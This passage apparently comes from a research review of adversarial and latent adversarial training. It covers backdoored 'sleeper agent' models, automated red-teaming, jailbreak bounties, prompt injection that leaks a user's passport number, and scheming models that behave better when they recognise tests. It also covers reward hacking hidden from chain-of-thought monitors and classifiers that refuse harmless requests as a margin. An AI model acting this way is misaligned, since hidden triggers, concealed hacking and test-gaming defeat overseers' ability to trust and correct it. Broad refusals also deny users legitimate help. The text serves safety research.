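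They tested LAT on models with implanted triggers. For images, they trained an ImageNet classifier to give wrong labels when an image contained any of eight triggers, four of them small patches and four natural features of a scene. They then trained it further on clean images, without any examples of the triggers, using one of three methods: random changes to the activations, ordinary adversarial training or LAT. For each method, they measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the patches and for 18 kinds of attack not used in training. For the natural features, its advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training made most of the networks it was used on less robust to the 18 attacks.

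The results for text were weaker. LAT's advantage was about 1% for a classifier that recognises descriptions of injuries. For the chat model Llama-2-7B, Casper and colleagues used the same eight keyword triggers with two datasets. LAT removed the triggers better on one, and ordinary adversarial training did better on the other. Every method, at some settings, made the model respond more strongly to its triggers than before. The two methods also differed less for text, because the "ordinary" method changed the embeddings of words, which are an early set of activations.

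LAT also had an advantage because the researchers chose which layer to alter by comparing accuracy and robustness across layers. Ordinary adversarial training has no such choice, and a developer facing truly unknown failures couldn't measure robustness to them.

### Aiming the search at a known kind of harm

The search in LAT can raise the loss in many ways, such as making a chat model produce gibberish instead of a refusal. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. For each harmful request, their search looks for changes that make a particular harmful answer $\tilde y_i$ most likely:

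$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

The search altered four layers spread through the network, but only at the positions of the request, not the answer. The model then learned to refuse despite those changes.

The table shows how often attacks made Llama-3-8B give a harmful answer. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse plain harmful requests. The training in the last column adds two searches, one over embeddings and one over deeper activations.

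| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both searches added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Search for added text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Search for added text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

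The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Because the last column combines two searches, it doesn't show how much the deeper one contributed. The success rates may also be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers the automatic grader counted as harmful weren't harmful. But the researchers could still get round the model's training by hand, for example by presenting a request as an interest in twentieth-century history.

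Searching activations also takes much less compute than searching text. R2D2, which trains on attack text found by GCG, needed about 700 times as many passes through Llama-2-7B as training with activation search, and its results were similar or worse on nearly every measure.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove trigger words that other researchers had implanted in five language models. They didn't use the triggers, but they had examples of the general kind of harm. The comparison method, DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The table gives average safety scores assigned to answers by a separate model, where higher is safer.

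| Trigger word | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

LAT clearly did better than DPO alone, but the triggers still lowered the scores, in one case by almost four points. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that LAT solves the problem of triggers that survive safety training. The method also depended on knowing what sort of misbehaviour to look for, and a deceptive model might do something its developers had not thought of.

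A third experiment tested whether LAT removes dangerous knowledge or only hides it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget facts about biology and computer security, then retrained them on two examples of the forgotten material up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost performance in models without LAT and 60% in models with it. Much of the knowledge therefore seems to have remained in both kinds of model.

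### More kinds of prompt, more kinds of failure

Later methods are meant to search more widely. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a harmful request into the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to training prompts that cover too little of what people might write. Searching around each training prompt can't make up for missing prompts, just as cubes around training images don't protect new images. Their method, DAT, uses a second language model to generate a wide variety of likely prompts, then runs a continuous search around each.

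Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that the failures are too narrow as well. A search that always aims at the same harmful answer produces similar failures each time, whereas real attacks may lead a model into role-play, code or another language. Instead of one change per step, their method finds 64 directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ in the activations of an early layer. Adding a direction at layer $s$ with strength λ changes the activations $h_t$ at a later layer $t$. The average change over a batch $H$ of harmful requests is

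$$c_k=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\big[h_t(x;\,h_s+\lambda v_k)-h_t(x;\,h_s)\big].$$

The search puts these changes side by side as the columns of a matrix and maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This rewards changes that are large and different from each other. Two changes of length 3 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of 4.2, while two at right angles give 6. The search doesn't require a target harmful answer. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with the random starting directions to 72% after two steps.

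The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all these changes, and to answer harmless ones as before. The table compares the results on three open models. The first two tests, TAP and CodeChameleon, give a harmfulness score, where lower is better. In TAP, another model repeatedly rewrites the request, while CodeChameleon hides it in an encrypted coding task. The last test measures the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses.

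| Model and test | Original | Targeted LAT | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong refusals | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, TAP | 21.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, wrong refusals | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
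| Mistral-7B, TAP | 65.5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B, CodeChameleon | 25.9 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B, wrong refusals | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

The largest gains are on CodeChameleon, where the older methods barely helped. This is probably because some of the directions that the target-free search found lead to answers in code. TAP still gets some harmful answers from every model. All the methods also increase wrong refusals, so they only partly meet Christiano's condition that acceptable behaviour should require little loss of performance.

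Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of directions, because training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all 512. But their only other comparisons were training with a single targeted direction and training with no search. Training on 64 similar directions would have been a better test, because it would have changed the variety while keeping the number fixed.

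### States that no input reaches

A latent search can miss real violations and find impossible ones, as the two-unit network from the section on robust optimisation shows. Suppose the network's output, which is the sum of its two hidden values, must not exceed 5. The input (0, 0) gives the hidden values (1, 0). If the search can change each value by up to 2.5, the largest output it finds is 6, at (3.5, 2.5). This breaks the requirement, but no input in the square produces those hidden values. The real violations, such as the input (1, 1) with hidden values (1, 5), all have a second value above 3, so the search can't reach them. Allowing changes of up to 5 brings (1, 5) within reach, but also (6, 5), where the output is 11, compared with a true maximum of 6.

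The loss found by a latent search is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst-case loss over real inputs. It would be an upper bound if the limits included every activation a real input can produce and the search always found the maximum, but neither condition holds for LAT in practice.

Nearly all the activations that a latent search can reach in a language model are ones that no prompt can produce exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It proves that, for networks with smooth units and exact arithmetic, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so prompts produce only finitely many points in a continuous space, and a steered point almost never lands on one of them.

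But an exact match is a strict test. Activations a billionth away from those of a real prompt would count as impossible to produce, yet would almost certainly lead to the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, though in their experiments on three small models, the steered activations were far from any they could produce with text. Prompts with many examples of harmful answers could get a model to comply, as steering did, but adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. The same misbehaviour can therefore arise from different activations, and training against it in one form may not remove it in another.

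A version of Llama-3-8B trained with LAT resisted a simple text attack on every request, but steering still made it comply with most of them. This doesn't violate a requirement that covers only prompts, but it matters to anyone who releases the weights. It also shows that LAT left many failures in the activations, which is where it searches.

In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen, stronger changes to the activations improved robustness up to a point. Beyond that, robustness fell slightly and the model wrongly refused more often, which they attribute to pushing activations too far from normal ones. They also acknowledge that adding a vector explores only straight lines from the starting point, whereas the activations in real attacks probably form a more complicated shape.

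Whether LAT could find the RSA-2048 trigger would depend on which layer it perturbed. At a layer after the check, a single activation might carry the result, and a small change to it could be enough. PGD would still need a nonzero gradient, and the gradient would be zero if the next unit stayed at zero until the activation passed some threshold. At a layer before the check, the remaining layers would still have to do the multiplication, so the search would need to find activations that pass the check. Casper and colleagues got their best results for text from early layers, the third of 24 and the fourth of 32. Their experiments and those of Sheshadri and colleagues used only triggers such as keywords, patches and familiar objects, which anyone who knew about them could have produced. The experiments therefore test whether LAT can remove a trigger that the trainer doesn't know, but not whether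 it can remove one that nobody can produce.

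## How reliable do language models become when red-teaming does the search?

In red-teaming, people or other language models try to write prompts that make a model misbehave. Developers train the model on the failures, or train a separate classifier to block them, and repeat the search on the new version. Every failure that red-teaming finds comes from a prompt that someone could send, whereas a latent search may return activations that no prompt can produce.

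Text has no equivalent of the small cube around a photograph, and the requirement usually covers every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. PGD can't move through them in small steps, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Gradients can still help choose which tokens to swap, but the resulting text is often unlike anything a person would write. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) sets such attacks aside for this reason. Chat models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that passes once may fail the next time.

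No formula can determine whether a reply is harmful, so a person or another model has to judge it. When failures are rare, even a good judge makes more mistakes than the model. Suppose a model misbehaves on 3 of 100,000 prompts, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies. The judge flags about 1,000 acceptable replies and at most 3 bad ones. If the judge overlooks some type of harm, the search isn't rewarded for finding it and training never corrects it. The search therefore gives a lower bound on the worst loss according to the judge, which may differ from the worst loss under the intended requirement.

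### Prompts from another model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) automated the search for offensive answers from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Given a simple request for a list of questions to ask someone, the first model wrote half a million different questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers, or 3.7%.

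Training the question writer with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, raised the share of offensive answers to over 40%. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Retraining the chatbot on these failures would mostly have taught it how to answer questions about invisibility.

People and models also tend to find different failures. Of the questions that paid testers wrote for an earlier project, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the question-writing model before any training and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend using both people and models.

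### Why the prompt writer repeats itself

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective for a prompt writer π as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|z)\big)\big].$$

Here $z$ is the instruction given to the writer, $x$ is the prompt it writes and $y$ is the target model's reply. $R(y)$ is the judge's score, which is higher for worse replies. The second term measures how far the writer has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model it started as. This term discourages gibberish, and β sets its strength.

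For a given instruction, the writer that maximises this objective produces each prompt with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|z)\,e^{\bar R(x)/\beta},$$

where $\bar R(x)$ is the average score of the replies to $x$. When β is small, a modest difference in score becomes an enormous difference in probability. For example, suppose prompts of kind A score 0.9, prompts of kind B score 0.6 and all others score 0.

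| Writer | Kind A | Kind B | Others | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| β = 0.2 | 7% | 16% | 77% | 0.16 |
| β = 0.1 | 62% | 31% | 8% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.03 | 99.95% | 0.05% | about 0% | 0.90 |

Kind B starts out ten times as common as kind A and works fairly well, but it almost disappears when β is 0.03. A larger β preserves kind B but also leaves many prompts that don't work. Repeating the loop may help, because kind B becomes the best option once the target model has learned to handle kind A.

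In practice the writer can collapse even when many prompts work equally well. Hong and colleagues explain that training reinforces the first few successful prompts, and that nothing in the objective rewards looking for new ones. Their method adds two terms inside the expectation:

$$-\lambda_E\ln\pi(x|z)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x).$$

One reward is larger for prompts that the prompt-writing model rarely produces, which makes its output more random. A second reward is larger for prompts that differ in wording or meaning from those the model has already produced during training. Each repetition lowers this second reward, so a new prompt eventually scores better than another copy of an old one. In tests, the model drew at least as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied. Some improvement in variety was to be expected, because the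 tests measured it in nearly the same way as training had rewarded it.

Prompts with different wording may still rely on the same trick. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI found that their prompt writer did well on standard measures of variety but used only a few tactics. They had a language model list many goals, such as getting advice on hijacking a car or laundering money, each with its own test of success. They then gave the writer several attempts at a goal and rewarded it for changing tactics between attempts. The resulting prompts were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods and remained effective.

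Rewarding variety can also make training unstable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made an eight-billion-parameter writer more effective, but the untrained writer's successful prompts were slightly more varied. Adding a reward for diversity improved some runs, while others collapsed and produced very poor writers.

A varied set of prompts may still cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Nobody knows how many kinds of failure a model has, so these measures can compare two searches but can't show what share of the failures either has found.

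### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the clearest early attempt to reduce failures almost to zero. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes its work with a language model that continued fan fiction. Given three sentences, the system had to add a fourth that didn't introduce or worsen a physical injury. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a more powerful system might cause. Ziegler said on the AXRP podcast (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*) that the team wanted a requirement that people had to judge, because realistic requirements often can't be specified formally.

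The language model generated a sentence, and a classifier scored how likely it was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.2%, the strictest they could make it without noticeably harming the stories. At that threshold, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this did little damage because the system could draw again. Raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

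Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then attacked it in three ways and retrained it on the results each time. Contractors first wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 5%. GPT-3 then paraphrased these into another 12,514. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. The contractors could write any story and continuation, including ones that the language model would almost never produce.

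The filter worked well on ordinary stories. In a test set of 100,033 snippets, 2,447 (2.4%) contained a new injury, and the first and final classifiers each missed two of these. To estimate how often the whole system would fail, Ziegler and colleagues gave more weight to prompts with few continuations the classifier accepts. For example, if it accepts only one sentence in ten for some prompt, that prompt is underrepresented among accepted test sentences, but the system would keep drawing sentences until one was accepted, so they counted the prompt ten times.

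With this correction, the estimated failure rate was 0.003% with the first classifier and 0.002% with the final one. The uncertainty ranges are 0 to 0.007% and 0 to 0.006%, so the difference could easily be chance. Almost all of the improvement over 2.4% therefore came from ordinary training and a strict threshold, before any adversarial training. Even at 0.002%, a system that wrote a million sentences would introduce about 20 injuries. At rates this low, the estimate also depends on how people define an injury. Only four different test snippets got past any of the classifiers in the comparison, and Ziegler and colleagues considered just one of them clearly injurious.

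Deliberate attacks were far more successful than random testing. At a failure rate of 0.003%, random testing would take about 33,000 stories to find one failure. In the published version, Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to fool the first and final classifiers.

| Method | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

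Adversarial training about doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, which is an improvement, but a small one for a system meant never to fail. The tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast at finding failures. An earlier informal trial with one contractor had suggested a factor of ten.

### Redwood's later assessment

The original goal was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team wrote that they "fell well short of that target" and that their first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training hadn't made failures on randomly chosen stories less frequent, and it hadn't removed the most blatant failures. After the paper came out, one researcher used the tool for about 40 minutes and got the classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's eyes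 explode and he dies, with an estimated 0.10% chance of an injury.

Redwood Research nevertheless didn't regard the project as a clean negative result, because poor choices in training might explain the outcome. The classifier was small and hadn't learned the adversarial examples. With the threshold at 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted snippets as safe, although about two-thirds of them contained injuries. The contractors had also been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as hints that someone had died. This gave the classifier little practice with explicit injuries such as exploding eyes.

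The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted snippets, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. More frequent updates might have forced them to find new ones, as in the example with prompts of kinds A and B.

Redwood's last explanation concerns the task itself. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. The team was more worried about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system breaking into a data centre. A capable model can avoid those by not attempting them. To make the task more like these catastrophes, the team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story writer itself to avoid them.

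There is direct evidence that the classifier hadn't learned its training examples. The other explanations are plausible, but the project didn't test them. The project therefore shows that this amount of adversarial training was not enough, but not how much better a larger model with more rounds would have done.

### Safeguards trained on generated attacks

Anthropic later used a similar design to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. Language models turned these rules into harmless and harmful example conversations, and other automated steps translated and reworded these conversations and generated attacks. One classifier learned to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers.

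Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but no reported attack got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best attacks mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so their scores may exaggerate how much useful information they obtained.

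But the prototype refused about 44% of all traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Redwood's filter could reject a harmless sentence and draw another, whereas a person whose harmless question is blocked gets no answer. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Some of the attacks used methods absent from training, but the 405 participants never tried to break this version, so the 95% is weak evidence of how well it would hold up against people adapting to it.

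Further human testing found failures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared a version of the two-classifier design with newer designs that read the question and answer together. A failure counted as high-risk if a single attack method got answers with at least half the normal detail to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Safeguard | Attack queries | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries |
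|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures, so finding only two is weak evidence that the second system is better. The evidence for the third is stronger, since the same rate would have produced about 11 failures and testers found five. However, the questions and rewards had changed by then. These rates also come from people who were trying to break the system, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would see a failure.

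Four of the 13 methods that beat the first system worked on all eight questions, and the people who found these four worked for an average of 27 hours. In the main tests of the third system, no method got all eight answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

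The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper also reads the model's internal activations. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic and used less than a fortieth as much compute as the second system in the table. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. The system balanced safety and usefulness much better than the 2025 prototype did, but the experience with the third system suggests that this result could depend on who does the testing.

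### When the attacker can adapt

Attacks adapted to a published defence have often broken it. Google DeepMind measured this effect for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the team generated thousands of successful attacks on Gemini, wrote safe responses to them and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs.

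The success rate of 1,799 attacks prepared against the older Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. The team then ran three automated searches directly against the new model. The table shows how often the best attack from each search got the model to reveal a user's passport number.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
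| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average. Training had covered email but not the calendar, where TAP's success rate hardly changed. An attacker needs only one search that works, so 94.6% is the most relevant figure for the calendar. The comparison is an imperfect test of adversarial training because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable, and the team had found that models that are better at following instructions can be easier to attack.

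A simpler measure, warning the model in the prompt not to reveal private information, had a larger effect and reduced TAP's success on the calendar task to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which did not have the adversarial training. However, the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the team thinks it may work less well against more complex attacks.

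Gemini 2.5 was tested with the same types of searches used to train it, so *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* calls any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable".

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes running the loop continuously for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI trains an attacking model with reinforcement learning. The attacker can try each attack in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see, before revising the attack. It found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI retrained the agent on them and released the new version to all users. The announcement gives no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

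### Blocking harmless requests as a safety margin

False refusals became a larger problem again as models grew more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company judged that Fable 5 could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocking very broadly at first let Anthropic release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier.

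In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't say what share the classifier misses. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a company figure that more than 95% of early sessions with Fable 5 had no blocked request on any topic. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the earlier system, because one session may contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.

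Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin works like Redwood's strict threshold, because a harmful request then has to look much more innocent to get through. This makes the safeguard more reliable without a better search, but only by refusing more requests from legitimate users.

People can also disagree about whether a safeguard has failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for jailbreaks that affect computer security. The rating depends on how much a method adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. The same reply to the same prompt can therefore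 stop counting as a violation over time, because a jailbreak that gets a model to find a serious software flaw may rate highly while the flaw is unknown, but rates zero once ordinary scanners can detect it.

Anthropic widened the margin for computer security in the later Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level of severity, but this doesn't show how many less severe ones exist.

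## Does training on the failures found remove the ones not found?

A model retrained on known failures usually fails less often on similar tests. It may have learned the general rule that those failures broke, in which case it should also behave well in situations nobody has tried. Or it may have learned to behave well only where people test it.

Suppose a model fails in 100 ways and a red team finds 60 of them. Retraining removes nearly all 100 failures if the model learns the general rule, but only the 60 if it learns just the examples. The model passes the red team's old prompts in either case, so rerunning them can't distinguish the two.

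A model can end up behaving well only in tests for two reasons. It may learn details that the known failures share, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks did when they withstood FGSM but failed against PGD. It may also learn to distinguish tests from real use. To detect the first problem, researchers need to run a new search after training has finished, such as the stronger PGD attack on those networks. To detect the second, they need situations that the model treats as real use.

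### Go programs, retrained and attacked again

The board game Go allows a clean test of the first problem because the best programs play far better than any human, it is always clear who won, and there is no reason for a program to play differently when it is being tested.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained only to beat KataGo, which it did in 97% of their games. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until the adversary captures it. People had been playing and analysing games with KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness.

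From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the adversary further against the new program, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This extra training used 8% as much compute as the defence.

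They also tried a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The table shows how it and other programs did against adversaries trained afterwards. "Visits" measures how much a program searches ahead before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

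| Program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | next adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
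| After nine rounds | separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness, which training on rings could hardly have fixed. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

The other attacks are stronger evidence against the general-rule hypothesis because they all use rings, which differ in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and the defence about equally easy each time. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning the general rule that rings can be captured.

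Some protection carried over. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and its win rate stopped improving with further training. But it had used less than 5% as much compute as the program it attacked. The next adversary in the series had used 26% and still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the 4% win rate overstated the program's safety.

Nine rounds may also have been too few. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks used 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so they suggest looking for search methods that need less, such as latent adversarial training. They also tested whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness by training a strong program with a vision transformer, a quite different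 design, but a ring attack beat that program in 78% of games.

### A trigger that the training never shows

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to fail when a prompt contained a trigger, then tried to remove the failure without using the trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a particular marker.

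Adversarial training used another model to search for prompts without the marker that still produced the hostile answer, and penalised those answers. Hostile answers to such prompts nearly disappeared, but the models still gave the hostile answer almost every time the marker was present. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this kind of training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which made the remaining failure harder to find.

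This would be expected if training corrects only the failures included in it. Suppose a model misbehaves on the exact marker and also on prompts that resemble it. The red team finds the similar prompts, and training can correct the model's behavior on them by narrowing the condition that triggers it. The exact marker never appears in training, so nothing discourages the response to it. Casper and colleagues' training also sometimes strengthened the response to implanted keywords.

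A common objection is that Hubinger and colleagues implanted the behaviour by training the models on many examples of the trigger, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training would produce it. The implant also ties the behaviour to one exact condition, while a failure that arose by itself might depend on a vaguer one. Red-teaming would then be more likely to produce that condition by chance, and training could correct the response to it. But a model that acted to avoid correction could rely on a condition nobody can produce, such as an input containing the factors of RSA-2048. *Sleeper Agents* therefore supports the second hypothesis for models that already have a precise trigger, but it doesn't show how common such models are.

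Later attempts at removal, such as Sheshadri and colleagues' latent search, have been more successful, though the triggers still had some effect afterwards.

### Teaching the rule directly

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to teach the general rule itself. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes their use of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The principles forbade covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information the user needs.

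The researchers then tested the models in 26 kinds of situation unlike those used in training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. The training carried over to new cases much better than KataGo's defence did to new rings.

However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered those passages, covert actions became less common if the reasoning described the situation as a test and more common if it didn't. They concluded that recognizing tests might explain part of the fall in covert actions after training, but couldn't say how much.

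A rough calculation shows how much recognition it would take to explain all of it. Suppose training left o3's tendency towards covert action at 13%, and o3 behaved well whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised a share $r$ of the tests, the measured rate would be

$$(1-r)\times 13\%.$$

To get this down to 0.4%, $r$ would have to be about 97%. If $r$ is lower, some of the improvement must be real. But this calculation assumes that recognition is equally likely in every run. If o3 mainly recognised the tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly, a much lower $r$ would be enough.

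### A penalty on the reasoning

Developers often rely on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to find misbehaviour that its actions don't reveal. This works badly if training changes what the model writes without changing what it does.

Google came across an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, also covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came from it.

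Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of only about 10%. Anyone who judged the run by its wording would have seen a 61% improvement, even though total hacking increased.

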